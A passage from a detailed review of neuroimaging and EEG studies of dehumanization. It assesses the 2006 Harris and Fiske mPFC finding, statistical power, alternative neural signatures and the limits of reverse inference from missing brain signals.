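A separate group of students rated how the people in the photographs made them feel. They felt much more disgust toward people responsible for their homelessness than toward the others (4.53 against 1.26) and much less pity (2.85 against 5.72). The people who evoked more disgust also produced more activity in both the lower mPFC and neighboring areas, whereas they should have produced less mPFC activity if disgust suppresses thought about a person's mind. The insula, which researchers often associate with disgust, was more active for the people who evoked less of it.

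Krendl and colleagues suggest that the mPFC result arose because participants were thinking about intentions. An embezzler has acted deliberately, so judging him involves asking what he intended. Disgust at someone who cheats a dying relative involves the same kind of judgment, unlike disgust at vomit. Disgust toward a homeless person can evidently accompany strong mPFC activity when the disgust has a moral cause, as Harris and Fiske think it does for low-low groups.

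The finding makes it unlikely that disgust alone keeps mPFC activity low. It does not refute the claim about spontaneous thought, because participants were given a story and asked for an impression. Krendl and colleagues interpreted the earlier results as showing that people consider the minds of homeless people only when a task requires it.

Krendl's *An fMRI investigation of the effects of culture on evaluations* (2015) compared 17 White American students with 17 Chinese students who had been in the United States for less than a year. Participants pressed a button to show whether they liked or disliked the person in each of 200 photographs, which included homeless people, older adults and controls of both ethnicities. The controls for the homeless people were also outdoors and lying down or slouching. This deals with a weakness of the 2006 study, whose disgust photographs differed from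 the others in visual complexity.

Krendl predicted that homeless people would evoke more activity in the insula and less in the lower mPFC. She emphasizes that both Chinese and American participants had more insula activity in response to homeless people than to the controls. Participants with more negative attitudes toward homeless people also had more insula activity. The study therefore conceptually replicates the insula finding in two cultures. It is less suited to comparing homeless people with older adults, a pitied group, because the photographs showed the homeless people's full bodies but only the older adults' faces.

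### An alcoholic's future

Dricu, Schüpbach and colleagues (2020), in *Group membership dictates the neural correlates of social optimism biases*, used all four quadrants of the model in a much larger sample of 45 Swiss students. Each quadrant had one cartoon character: a student, an elderly person, a businessperson and an alcoholic. Participants estimated how likely each character was to experience 16 desirable and 16 undesirable events. They expected more good events than bad for the first three characters, and the reverse for the alcoholic.

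The student character evoked more activity in the lower mPFC than the elderly person, the businessperson or the alcoholic did. The peak was less than a centimeter from the one Harris and Fiske had found for admired groups in 2006, although pitied and envied groups had also activated this area in their study. Dricu and colleagues think participants were drawing on their own experience to judge someone like themselves.

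In the upper mPFC, nearly four centimeters higher, the alcoholic evoked more activity than the elderly person or the businessperson. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if low-low groups did not activate the mPFC. Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji had found this same part of the mPFC most active when people formed impressions of others.

Like the food question, however, the task made participants think about the alcoholic, so it could not show what they would have thought unprompted. A single cartoon alcoholic may also evoke a different response from 12 or more photographs of homeless people and addicts. The experiment is a conceptual test of how the brain distinguishes the four quadrants. Its results differ from those of 2006 but do not show that the earlier results were due to chance.

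One of the 2006 findings was that admired, pitied and envied groups all engage the same area because each seems warm, competent or both. Dricu and colleagues also write that this finding "has not been replicated," but they do not say the same about the weak response to groups seen as neither warm nor competent.

### Repetition suppression

Brain areas that represent something tend to respond less when people see or read about it twice in a row. Researchers use this effect, called repetition suppression, to find where the brain stores particular information. For example, an area may represent "the rich" as a group if it responds less to a sentence about rich people when the previous sentence was also about rich people than when it was about the poor.

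Delplanque and Van Overwalle used this method in the Belgian study for which they collected their own warmth and competence ratings. They predicted mPFC effects for every group except the low-low one. Participants read pairs of sentences, such as one about military people sensing a refreshing breeze and another about military people being proud of their nation, and rated how typical the second description was. In other pairs, the first sentence was about a different group. For each pair, the researchers computed a suppression index:

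suppression index = signal for the second sentence − signal for the first

In a hypothetical example, both sentences raise the signal by 0.5 percent when they are about different groups, so the index is 0. When they are about the same group, the second raises it by only 0.3 percent, so the index is −0.2. Suppression means the index is lower when the group repeats than when it changes.

The researchers found no reliable suppression in the mPFC for any group. The clearest pattern was in the right posterior STS, for rich and poor people. They found no such pattern for welfare recipients, which they describe as consistent with the 2006 study. But the pattern was also missing for military people, whom Belgians rated as warm and competent, so its absence for welfare recipients cannot support the idea that groups rated low on both warmth and competence are special.

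The missing mPFC effects are not good evidence against the 2006 finding either. Repetition suppression measures how much a response changes, not how strong it is. An area could respond strongly to every sentence about people, without distinguishing one group from another, and show no suppression. Each sentence also came an average of 6.5 seconds after the previous one, when the blood response to that one was near its peak, so the two responses may have overlapped.

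The sample was also small. To keep the session under 45 minutes, the researchers split 30 students into two groups of 15. One group read about military people and welfare recipients, and the other read about rich and poor people, so no participant read about both welfare recipients and the poor, the Belgian examples of a despised group and a pitied one.

Delplanque and Van Overwalle also mention an EEG study as showing a pattern similar to that of the 2006 experiment. In the EEG study, pairs of low-low groups produced a larger early electrical response than other pairs. This suggests that the brain treats low-low groups differently, but it does not replicate the weaker response to them found in 2006.

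### How small an effect these studies could detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. It depends on the number of participants and the size of the effect, which researchers often express as Cohen's d. For a comparison within the same people, d is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. A d of 1.0 means the average difference is as large as its typical variation between participants.

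Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at the .05 level. The smallest effect that reaches this standard is approximately:

d = (t₁ + t₂) / √n

Here n is the number of participants, t₁ is the cutoff for significance, and t₂ is the extra margin needed to pass the cutoff 80 percent of the time. With 10 participants, t₁ is 2.26 and t₂ is 0.88, so d is 3.14 / 3.16, or about 1.0. At the stricter .01 level that Harris and Fiske used, t₁ is 3.25 and d rises to about 1.3.

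These figures give another reason not to rely on the difference between "significant" and "not significant" in 2006. If all four kinds of photographs evoked the same mPFC response, with a d of 1.0, each would have had about an even chance of passing the .01 cutoff. If the four outcomes were also independent, exactly three would pass about a quarter of the time. They shared the same participants and baseline, so the real figure would differ, but three passes and one miss would not be surprising.

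| Study | People scanned | Relation to the 2006 study | Smallest d at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Fiske, 2006 | 10 | Original | 1.0 |
| Krendl and colleagues, 2006 | 22 | Parallel study of other groups | 0.63 |
| Harris and Fiske, 2011 | 20 | Extension | 0.66 |
| Cikara and colleagues, 2011 | 21 | Extension | 0.64 |
| Krendl and colleagues, 2012 | 16 | Extension | 0.75 |
| Krendl, 2015 | 17 in each group | Conceptual replication | 0.72 |
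| Dricu and colleagues, 2020 | 45 | Conceptual test, all quadrants | 0.43 |
| Delplanque and Van Overwalle, 2026 | 15 in each group | Conceptual test, different measure | 0.78 |

The last column applies the formula to a two-sided test within one group. Delplanque and Van Overwalle's figure is 0.76 within one group and 1.05 for comparisons between their two groups. All these values are optimistic because they assume a single test at the .05 level. Researchers who search the whole brain use stricter cutoffs and can detect only larger effects.

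The most important comparison, between despised and pitied groups, may involve a much smaller effect. The rough estimate from the 2006 data was a t of 0.76 in a sample of 10, which corresponds to a d of 0.24. A study would need about 140 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. The estimate of t assumed that people's responses to the two kinds of photographs correlated at .5. If they correlated at .9, about 30 participants would be enough.

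A convincing direct replication would scan roughly 100 or more people and use many photographs of each group. The researchers would register in advance which mPFC voxels they planned to measure and test the difference between disgust and pity directly.

### Whether the signal predicts behavior

Harris and Fiske suggested that dehumanized perception could help explain atrocities, which assumes that the signal is related to how people treat others. *Neural response to evaluating depression predicts perceivers' mental health treatment recommendations* (2017), by Krendl and Cassidy, describes that relationship as largely unexplored and examines whether people who are not depressed would recommend treatment to someone who is.

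In the first of two studies, 70 students read about a person with symptoms of depression and another with migraines. They rated how distressing each condition was and how likely they would be to recommend professional treatment if the person were a friend. Students who thought depression was more serious than migraines were more willing to recommend treatment for it. Beliefs about whether depressed people were responsible, threatening or able to change did not predict this willingness.

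In the second study, the researchers scanned people without depression as they evaluated others presented as depressed. The upper mPFC was more active during these evaluations. Its activity was linked to how willing participants said they were to recommend treatment, and their belief that depression is distressing statistically accounted for the link. One interpretation is that people who thought more about the depressed person also recognized more of the person's suffering, and so wanted to help.

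This is some evidence that the signal relates to concern for others, but it is indirect because participants only reported what they would do. The statistical analysis also cannot show which came first, since people who already believed depression is distressing may have paid more attention to those who had it.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to the 2006 finding. Krendl and Cassidy describe that finding as reduced activity in the upper mPFC, but two years earlier Krendl had placed it in the lower mPFC, which matches Harris and Fiske's coordinates. In Dricu and colleagues' study, activity in the upper mPFC did not predict how pessimistic participants were about the alcoholic's future (the correlations were −.09 on the right and .05 on the left).

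The experiment with stories about homelessness suggests that more mPFC activity can accompany less concern. People who were responsible for becoming homeless evoked more mPFC activity, but raters were much less willing to help them (2.96, against 5.63 for the others). Thinking about what someone intended can be a step toward blaming them. Because the raters were not the people scanned, the comparison cannot show whether the participants with the strongest response were the least willing to help. None of these experiments measured how the scanned participants treated a homeless person or an addict.

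## Other proposed brain signatures of dehumanization

Harris and Fiske treated dehumanization as a failure to think about someone's mind, so they looked for it in the mPFC. Other researchers define it as seeing people as similar to animals, machines or dolls. They have found different signs of it in the brain, mostly outside the mPFC.

### People depicted as animals or machines

Jack, Dawson and Norr (2013), in *Seeing human*, started from Haslam's distinction between likening people to animals and likening them to machines. They tested whether each has its own pattern of activity across two networks of brain regions.

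The default mode network is a set of brain regions that are usually more active during rest than during demanding tasks. It includes the mPFC and an area on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain. Its activity also tends to rise when people reason about mental states. The task-positive network, which includes areas on the outer sides of the frontal and parietal lobes, is more active during many tasks that require focused attention. Reasoning about how physical objects behave tends to raise activity in this network and lower it in the default mode network.

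Because activity in the two networks often changes in opposite directions, some neuroscientists concluded that each network suppresses the other. If so, a perceiver might ignore someone's mind because mechanical thinking has suppressed thoughts about it. *Dehumanization in organizational settings* (Christoff, 2014) describes a looser relationship, in which the networks can be active together when people watch films, think creatively or let their minds wander, and activity in one can fall without rising in the other.

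In their first study, Jack and colleagues showed participants images with spoken stories. Some stories likened people to animals or machines, and others emphasized the differences. For example, someone drank from a puddle in an animal-like depiction, and someone took an exam in a humanizing one. In the second study, participants saw pictures of humans, animals and machines without stories.

Pictures of humans and humanizing stories produced relatively high activity in the default mode network and relatively low activity in the task-positive network. Animal-like depictions differed from humanizing ones mainly in regions associated with mechanical reasoning rather than mentalizing. This implies that mainly the machine-like depictions changed activity in the default mode network. Christoff cites the same experiments as evidence that activity in this network can fall while activity in the task-positive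 network stays the same.

The results of Jack and colleagues fit poorly with the 2006 interpretation. Someone who thinks of homeless people and addicts as dirty and unable to control themselves is likening them to animals rather than machines. In that case, the results would predict more activity in the task-positive network rather than less activity in the mPFC.

The researchers also searched for regions that were more active for humans in the comparisons from both studies and found only one, the parietal area often described as the hub of the default mode network. The mPFC was not consistently more active for humans, even compared with actual animals and machines. It may have narrowly missed the threshold in one of the comparisons, so this result does not show that the mPFC responds equally to people and machines.

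The pictures and stories also differed in ways other than humanness. Bruneau and colleagues point out that the human faces in the second study were still, while the animals were in motion, such as a bat in flight. A story about someone drinking from a puddle is stranger than one about an exam. Participants may have tried to work out why anyone would drink from a puddle, which could engage the task-positive network without making the person seem less human.

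### Rating how evolved a group is

Bruneau and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the names of groups instead of pictures and asking participants directly how human each group was. They recruited 27 adults in the Boston area and excluded three who moved too much in the scanner, leaving 24.

Participants rated ten targets: Americans, Europeans, surgeons, Muslims, Roma (under the label "Gypsies"), homeless people, toddlers, puppies, rats and robots. They rated each target on the Ascent scale and on how much they liked it, how similar it was to themselves and how varied its members were. For each rating, they had six seconds to move an arrow to a position from 0 to 20. Each scanner run included all 40 combinations of target and scale, and participants completed six to eight runs.

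On the Ascent scale, Americans, Europeans and surgeons averaged 18.0, while Muslims, Roma and homeless people averaged 16.0. Puppies scored 6.4 and rats 4.0. Toddlers, whom few people despise, scored about 11, well below homeless people at 15.8.

The simplest way to find brain activity specific to dehumanization would be to compare Ascent ratings with liking ratings. But the Ascent scale shows human figures, which can activate areas that respond to faces and bodies no matter what the participant is judging. The researchers therefore used a parametric analysis, which tests whether the signal rises or falls with a participant's ratings on the same scale. In simplified form, it fits this equation to each voxel:

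signal = b₀ + b₁(r − r̄) + e

Here r is the rating on a trial and r̄ is the participant's average rating on that scale. The coefficient b₀ is the response to a target with an average rating, b₁ is the change in signal for each point on the scale, and e is noise.

In an invented example, r̄ is 12, b₀ is 0.40 percent and b₁ is −0.02 percent. The predicted signal is 0.28 percent for Americans rated 18 and 0.56 percent for rats rated 4. A voxel that responded only to the figures on the scale would have a high b₀, but its b₁ would be zero because the figures are the same on every trial.

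The researchers searched the whole brain and corrected for the number of tests. Four areas were more active the less human a target was rated. One was in the left inferior frontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe, and two were in the left inferior parietal cortex, further back. The fourth was in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. A fifth area, in the posterior cingulate cortex, also near the midline, was more active the more participants liked a target.

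No brain area became reliably more active as ratings rose toward "fully human." If mPFC activity reflected how human someone seems, the mPFC should have done so.

Activity in one mPFC area followed ratings of similarity to oneself, but only at a more lenient, uncorrected threshold (t = 4.09). The area's peak was less than a centimeter from one that Harris and Fiske reported in 2006, so similarity may be an alternative explanation for their result. However, the paper's main text does not report a direct test of whether activity in this area followed similarity more closely than humanity.

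### Measuring each area in people who did not help to find it

The researchers next tested whether each area tracked one rating in particular. Measuring an area in the same participants whose scans they had used to find it would have been double dipping.

They avoided this with a leave-one-out procedure. They located an area using 23 participants, measured its response in the remaining participant, and repeated this for all 24. Noise in a person's scan therefore could not influence where they measured that person's response. They then used all four ratings together to predict the response, to test whether each rating was still related to it after adjusting for the other three.

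| Area | Rating it followed | Still followed it after adjustment | Followed it more closely than the competing rating | Distinguished low-status from high-status groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left inferior frontal | Ascent | Yes | Yes | Nearly (p = .074) |
| Left inferior parietal (both areas) | Ascent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Precuneus | Ascent | Nearly (p = .084) | No | Yes (p = .018) |
| Posterior cingulate | Liking | Yes | Yes | No |

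The competing rating in the fourth column is liking for the first three rows and the Ascent scale for the last.

Bruneau and colleagues consider the left inferior frontal area the best candidate for a signature of dehumanization. During Ascent ratings, its response averaged 0.50 for animals, 0.30 for low-status groups and 0.14 for high-status groups. But the difference between low-status and high-status groups, which matters most for dehumanization, was not significant after correction (d = 0.49). By the power formula used earlier, a study of 24 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.60 or more.

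Activity in the precuneus differed between the two kinds of human groups, but it did not track the Ascent scale significantly more closely than it tracked the other ratings. Therefore, no area passed every test the researchers had set for a signature of dehumanization.

The frontal area also did not clearly separate humanity from similarity, as the difference between its relationships with those two ratings was only marginally significant (p = .086). The paper reports t = 2.97 for this comparison, which would normally be highly significant. However, the paper's printed t values match their p values only if they are actually t squared, so the correct t is about 1.72, below the significance cutoff of 1.97.

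### What the double dissociation shows

The paper's main conclusion is a double dissociation between dehumanization and dislike. Activity in the left inferior frontal and parietal areas tracked Ascent ratings more closely than liking, and the reverse was true in the posterior cingulate.

Together, the two results are good evidence that judging how evolved a group is and judging how much one likes it involve partly different brain processes. The frontal result alone could have arisen because the Ascent scale produced a stronger signal everywhere, for example because it was harder to use. That would not explain why activity in another area followed liking more closely.

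Differences in brain activity between Ascent and thermometer ratings do not show that the attitudes behind the ratings are separate. A participant who dislikes Muslims might give them a low score on both scales for that reason. The Ascent scale requires him to compare them with pictures of human ancestors, while the thermometer requires him to consult his feelings. These tasks could engage different brain areas even though the same dislike determined both scores.

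The animal ratings partly address this objection. Participants liked puppies (15.5) more than Americans (15.0) but rated them far lower on the Ascent scale. Including puppies helped the researchers separate the two ratings statistically, but some of the evidence therefore comes from the difference between people and animals. That part of the evidence does not show how well the ratings can be separated when participants judge only people.

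The function of the left inferior frontal area is also uncertain. Jack and colleagues attribute its activity to the task-positive network suppressing thoughts about minds. If so, activity in mentalizing regions should have fallen as targets seemed less human. Bruneau and colleagues did not find such a drop, though they note that their study may have been too small to detect one.

They prefer the explanation that the area responds to social rank. In one earlier study, a nearby area was more active when people judged the relative status of celebrities than when they judged their age, gender or fame. In another, an overlapping area responded more to people with little money than to people with a lot. Peak activity in both studies was about 1.5 centimeters from the peak in the dehumanization study. If this explanation is right, activity there does not by itself show that someone sees a group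 as less human, because people regularly recognize that others are poor or of low rank without dehumanizing them.

The response could also reflect participants holding back socially unacceptable answers about low-status groups. The researchers consider this unlikely because animals evoked the strongest response, and participants had no reason to hide the view that animals are not human. The difficulty of the ratings could still have contributed, since it is not obvious where a puppy belongs on the Ascent scale.

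### Dolls among human faces

A third line of research uses EEG to measure how clearly the brain distinguishes people from humanlike objects. Researchers average the electrical response to many pictures of the same kind, so that unrelated activity largely cancels out. Comparing the remaining positive and negative waves for two kinds of pictures shows when the brain begins to respond to them differently.

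This research focuses on two waves. The N170 is a negative wave that peaks about 170 milliseconds after a picture appears and is particularly strong for faces. The P300 is a positive wave that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after the picture appears. It is larger when a rare item interrupts a series of similar ones, and it grows the more that item differs from the rest.

Vaes, Cristoforetti and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing neural responses towards objectified human targets and objects*, used the P300 to study sexual objectification. Participants saw many photographs of women or men in swimwear or underwear, with occasional doll-like versions of the same people. To make these, the researchers blended 30 percent of each person's face with 70 percent of a doll's and blurred the visible skin. They reasoned that if people see women as similar to objects, a doll should stand out less among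 pictures of women.

In the first experiment, with 18 participants, dolls produced a smaller increase in the P300 when shown among pictures of women than among pictures of men (partial eta squared was .49 to .56, depending on the part of the scalp). A second experiment with fully clothed models found no such difference. Vaes and colleagues compared the two experiments directly and confirmed that the effect depended on clothing (p = .005).

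The female dolls may have been harder to recognize. Participants in the first experiment correctly identified 79 percent of them, compared with 85 percent of the male dolls. This may be because the researchers made the dolls by blurring the skin in photographs. Blurring removes body hair and muscle definition, so it may change a photograph of a man in underwear more than one of a woman. Clothing would hide most of that difference. However, people who sorted the pictures in an online questionnaire correctly identified both male and female dolls 98 percent of the time, though they may not have been under the same time pressure.

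*The timeline of mentalization* (Ruzzante and Vaes, 2021) applied the method to group membership. One study used Black and White faces, and the other used faces presented as Italian (the participants' own group) or Romanian. The N170 was the first response to differ between human and doll-like faces. The P300 differed less between human and doll-like faces when the faces belonged to the other group.

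The researchers concluded that people first detect whether something has a mind, which the N170 reflects, and then decide how much of a mind to attribute to it, which the P300 reflects. On this account, group membership mainly affects the second step. As evidence, the P300 difference correlated with scores on an implicit test of how strongly participants associated each group's faces with words about the mind rather than the body, while the N170 did not.

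A later experiment did not find the group effect. Ruzzante and Vaes (2024), in *Configural face processing and its influence on the timeline of mentalization*, tested 28 Italians with photographs of White men. The same faces were labeled "Italian" for some participants and "Romanian" for others, so the two groups' faces did not differ in appearance. Each participant classified 1,600 pictures as human or doll, and 20 percent were dolls. In half the blocks, the faces were upside down, which makes faces harder to recognize and, in earlier research, made people attribute fewer human qualities to them.

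The P300 was much larger for dolls than for human faces (16.8 against 7.6 microvolts), but the size of this difference did not depend on nationality (p = .85). The difference was about 8 percent smaller for upside-down faces than for upright ones (8.8 against 9.6 microvolts, p = .005). The correlation with the implicit test was .37 and narrowly missed significance (p = .064).

Ruzzante and Vaes suggest that participants paid little attention to nationality because the label appeared only at the start of each block. *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, a review written by Vaes, Ruzzante and others, likewise treats this experiment as the one exception among four studies. But the exception matters because the experiment changed only what participants believed about the faces. The result for Black and White faces could have a visual explanation. People find it harder to tell apart faces from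 other ethnic groups, so they may also find it harder to distinguish those faces from dolls.

### Whether telling a doll from a person involves its mind

The two-phase account assumes that people who distinguish a human face from a doll are detecting a mind. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology article *group membership shapes mind perception* illustrates why this seems plausible. Its author briefly mistook a large clown doll in a car seat for an abandoned baby, then realized that it was a doll and so could not feel anything or need help.

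However, people can tell two things apart without thinking about every difference between them. Participants in the 2024 experiment had to sort dolls from humans, and they could recognize a doll by its smooth skin and painted eyes. They were not asked to consider what either might think or feel.

The results give reasons to doubt that the N170 wave reflects mind detection. At the top of the head, it averaged −3.5 microvolts for human faces and −3.2 for dolls. Turning a face upside down changed it about five times as much, from −2.6 to −4.1. If a stronger N170 meant that people were more likely to detect a mind, they should detect minds more easily in upside-down faces, but the researchers expected the opposite.

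At an electrode above the right ear, close to where researchers usually measure the N170, responses to human and doll faces differed detectably only when the faces were upside down (p = .57 for upright faces). According to the later review, however, the early distinction between humans and dolls appeared regardless of how the researchers altered the faces.

Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026) describe an experiment by another team in which doll and human faces both produced a stronger N170, but only human faces produced a sustained response after 400 milliseconds. This fits the view that the N170 responds to faces in general, and suggests that the brain recognizes a face first and distinguishes living faces later.

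The P300 is even less specific to minds, since a rare tone among common ones also produces it. A smaller P300 means that the doll stood out less, which could have several causes. The task may have been harder with upside-down faces, which participants took about 39 milliseconds longer to sort. A late response may also reflect a violated expectation about how people look. *Humanness as social normativity* reports that faces that looked less human produced brain responses similar to those for information that contradicts a stereotype.

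The correlation with the implicit test is the best evidence that the P300 difference is related to attributing minds to others. But both measures compare the participants' own group with another group. Participants who favor their own group, or pay more attention to its faces, might score higher on both without denying anyone a mind. Researchers could test this by adding a control task with the same faces, such as detecting rare photographs with a different background. If group membership affected the P300 as much in that task, the effect would not be specific to telling humans from dolls.

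### Where the findings conflict with the mPFC claim

In all three lines of research, participants judged or looked at nonhumans as well as people, so researchers could compare responses to some people with responses to animals or objects. Researchers reported some resemblance in each line, but the frontal cortex evidence for low-status groups is weak and the EEG evidence for national groups is inconsistent.

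Both fMRI studies also found peaks in the left inferior frontal cortex. The peaks that Jack and colleagues found for animals and animal-like behavior are within a centimeter of the one that Bruneau and colleagues found for Ascent ratings. Activity there rises when people or animals seem less human. Harris and Fiske instead proposed a weaker response in a different part of the brain as the signature of dehumanization.

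Neither fMRI study found that the mPFC reliably distinguishes targets that seem human from those that do not. This conflicts with treating mPFC activity as a general measure of perceived humanity, but less clearly with the narrower claim about spontaneous thought. Rating how evolved homeless people are requires participants to think about them. Like the question about food preferences, this could raise mPFC activity that would have been low if participants had only looked at a photograph. The second study by Jack and colleagues is harder to explain this way because it used pictures without a story, but it did not compare despised groups with others.

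The EEG experiments cannot settle the matter, because scalp electrodes locate brain activity only roughly and none of the experiments showed homeless people or addicts. Their two-phase interpretation holds that perceivers detect the other person's mind before denying part of it, whereas Harris and Fiske propose that perceivers do not spontaneously consider the mind of someone they dehumanize. A weak mPFC response is compatible with both accounts, because the fMRI signal takes seconds to peak and cannot show whether a perceiver noticed a mind for a few hundred milliseconds and then lost interest.

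Bruneau and colleagues suggest comparing brain activity when people judge groups with activity when they look at them without judging. If the mPFC response to homeless people were weak only during looking, and the left inferior frontal response were strong only during judging, the two responses would probably reflect different things. The weak mPFC response might be a sign of overlooking someone's mind, and the strong inferior frontal response a sign of ranking that person below others.

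## Inferring a missing thought from a missing signal

Harris and Fiske had no direct record of what the students in the scanner were thinking. They inferred from weak mPFC activity that the students were not considering the minds of homeless people and addicts. Earlier the same year, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack had published a critique of this kind of reasoning, called reverse inference.

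Imaging experiments usually start with a mental process, such as mentalizing, and look for the brain areas involved. Reverse inference starts with the brain area. A researcher sees activity in the mPFC, knows that earlier studies found it during mentalizing, and concludes that these participants were mentalizing too. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of such arguments and admitted to having made them himself. They are not logically valid, because other mental processes may also activate the mPFC.

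The logic changes when the conclusion rests on a missing signal. If rain always wets the street, a dry street proves that it has not rained. If mentalizing always activates the mPFC and the scanner always detects that activity, a missing signal would prove that nobody was mentalizing. Harris and Fiske come close to asserting the first premise in their abstract, where they call the mPFC "necessary for social cognition." But no scanner always detects mPFC activity, and a study of 10 people is especially likely to miss it.

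### Bayes' rule for a brain scan

Since neither premise is certain, Poldrack restated the problem in terms of probability. He used Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. If M stands for mentalizing and A for activity in the brain region, the rule is:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

The vertical bar means "given." P(M) is the prior, or how likely mentalizing seemed before anyone looked at the scan, considering the task. P(A | M) is how often the region is active when people mentalize, and P(A | not M) is how often it is active when they do not. The larger the first is relative to the second, the more selective the region is for mentalizing. For a missing signal, the rule becomes:

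P(not M | not A) = P(not A | not M) × P(not M) / [P(not A | not M) × P(not M) + P(not A | M) × P(M)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentalizing occurs in 100 of 200 cases. It activates a region in 80 of them, and other processes activate the region in 40 of the 100 cases without mentalizing. Activity therefore raises the probability of mentalizing from 50 percent to 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. The region is inactive in 20 cases with mentalizing and 60 without, so inactivity raises the probability of no mentalizing from 50 percent to 60 out of 80, or 75 percent.

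Now suppose that a small study detects only half of the activity that occurs. It finds activity in 40 of 100 cases with mentalizing and 20 of 100 cases without, which leaves 60 and 80 null results. A null result therefore raises the probability of no mentalizing only to 80 out of 140, or 57 percent.

| Result | Study detects all activity | Study detects half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 67% chance of mentalizing | 67% chance of mentalizing |
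| No activity | 75% chance of no mentalizing | 57% chance of no mentalizing |

In this example, missing half of the activity does not weaken the inference from a signal, but it makes the inference from a missing signal almost useless. The detection rate is plausible, since the 2006 study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a response as large as d = 1.0.

The inference also depends on the prior. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that students would ignore a homeless man's mind should raise that estimate to only 25 percent after the small study's null result.

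Poldrack applied the rule to data from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He chose Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. It was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons involving language (19 percent) and 199 of the 2,353 others (8 percent). If the prior probability of language processing is 50 percent, activity in Broca's area raises it to 69 percent.

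The Bayes factor expresses the same result as a ratio. It is the odds after seeing the evidence divided by the odds before, which here is 2.3. By convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and more than 10 is strong.

Poldrack did not calculate what a missing signal in Broca's area, one of the best-known language areas, would imply, but the same counts can be used to work it out. The area was inactive in 81 percent of the language comparisons and 92 percent of the others. Inactivity is therefore almost no evidence that people were not using language, since it raises the probability from 50 to only 53 percent. Some of the language studies may have been too small to detect a response, and others may have used tasks that do not engage the area.

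When Poldrack widened the region from a 4-millimeter cube to a 40-millimeter cube, the Bayes factor for activity fell from 4.5 to 1.7, because a larger region contains areas that do different things. A claim about "the mPFC" as a whole is therefore less well supported than a claim about a particular spot within it.

In the formula, mentalizing and activity are either present or absent, but Harris and Fiske found a weaker average response. This could mean that fewer students thought about the minds of homeless people, or that just as many did but more briefly. It could also mean that students did less of something else that activates the region.

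### What else activates the mPFC

Many tasks that do not involve another person's mind also activate the mPFC. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) compared four tasks with control tasks while scanning 35 students in Japan. In the first two, students judged whether personality traits described themselves and whether they described a close friend; the control task was judging whether the traits were good or bad. In the third, they recalled events from their own lives, and in the control task they recalled general knowledge. In the fourth, they reported whether pictures of objects, animals and scenery made them feel positive or negative, and in the control task they reported whether each picture showed an indoor or outdoor scene.

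Thinking about oneself, a friend, a memory and a feeling all activated the same part of the mPFC, with no detectable difference in strength (p = .94). Only judgments about the friend required thinking about another person.

The question about feelings closely resembles the one students answered in the 2006 experiment. Disgust may have evoked less mPFC activity because students recognized it more easily than envy or pity and so had less to examine.

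The 2006 data give two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole result. Students who looked at objects answered the same question about their emotions but showed almost no mPFC activity. The pattern of answers also does not fit this explanation. Students agreed least with the predicted emotion for the envy pictures, which suggests that envy was the hardest to identify, but they agreed most for the pity pictures, not the disgust pictures.

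The inference is harder still because the 2006 peaks lie low in the mPFC. *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* describes two meta-analyses in which the lower mPFC was more active when people judged their own personality traits than when they judged someone else's. It also describes a gradient in which judgments about oneself are more strongly associated with lower areas and judgments about others with upper ones.

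According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, a meta-analysis across many kinds of tasks confirms that activity in the lower mPFC also tracks how much people value something. In one experiment, participants found a product more pleasant, and had more activity in this area, when it was labeled as expensive. The review adds that the area is also active during moral judgment, planning and thoughts about oneself, and cites Poldrack's warning against inferring any one of these from the activity alone.

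Several kinds of tasks also activate a neighboring area. *What can case-control comparisons of neural drug cue reactivity tell us*, a 2026 meta-analysis of addiction research, identified a cluster in the ventral anterior cingulate cortex and used a database to find which kinds of tasks activate it. These included tasks involving reward, reasoning, social cognition and memory.

The division of the mPFC into a lower part for the self and an upper part for others is not strict. In a 2025 study, *Neural representations in mPFC and insula encode individual differences*, the lower mPFC unexpectedly helped explain how accurately people estimated others' preferences. Activity in the upper and lower parts was also more closely coordinated in more accurate participants. The lower mPFC can therefore contribute to mentalizing, but weak activity there is poorer evidence that mentalizing is missing than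 weak activity in the upper part would be. Harris and Fiske do not report a separate test of the upper part.

Even when mPFC activity reflects mentalizing, the perceiver may not be seeing a human being. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, scanned people as they considered individuals and organizations such as corporations. The level of activity in the mPFC and other mentalizing regions did not differ between the two, whether participants read about beliefs and wishes or only had to predict what the person or organization would do.

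A larger database may not solve the problem of poor selectivity. Neurosynth, which covers more than 14,000 studies, automatically links the words in each paper to the locations of brain activity it reports. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is active during many kinds of tasks, is selective for pain. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, recount the dispute that followed.

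Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected that their main analysis compared pain with only three other groups of terms. They had also ranked the terms by z-score, which measures confidence that an association exists. Yarkoni explains in *Still not selective* that a z-score does not measure support for a reverse inference. Even a tiny association can have a high z-score if the database is very large.

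Neurosynth's probabilities are also limited by their priors. Pain appears in about 3.5 percent of imaging studies and memory in 16 percent, so Neurosynth gives every term a prior of 50 percent to make the terms comparable. None of these figures estimates how often people feel pain or remember something in daily life. A database therefore cannot supply the prior probability that a student who sees a homeless man will think about the man's mind.

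### Whether people can mentalize without the mPFC

Selectivity concerns how often the region is active when people are not mentalizing. An inference from a missing signal depends even more on how often people mentalize without activating the region enough for a scanner to detect.

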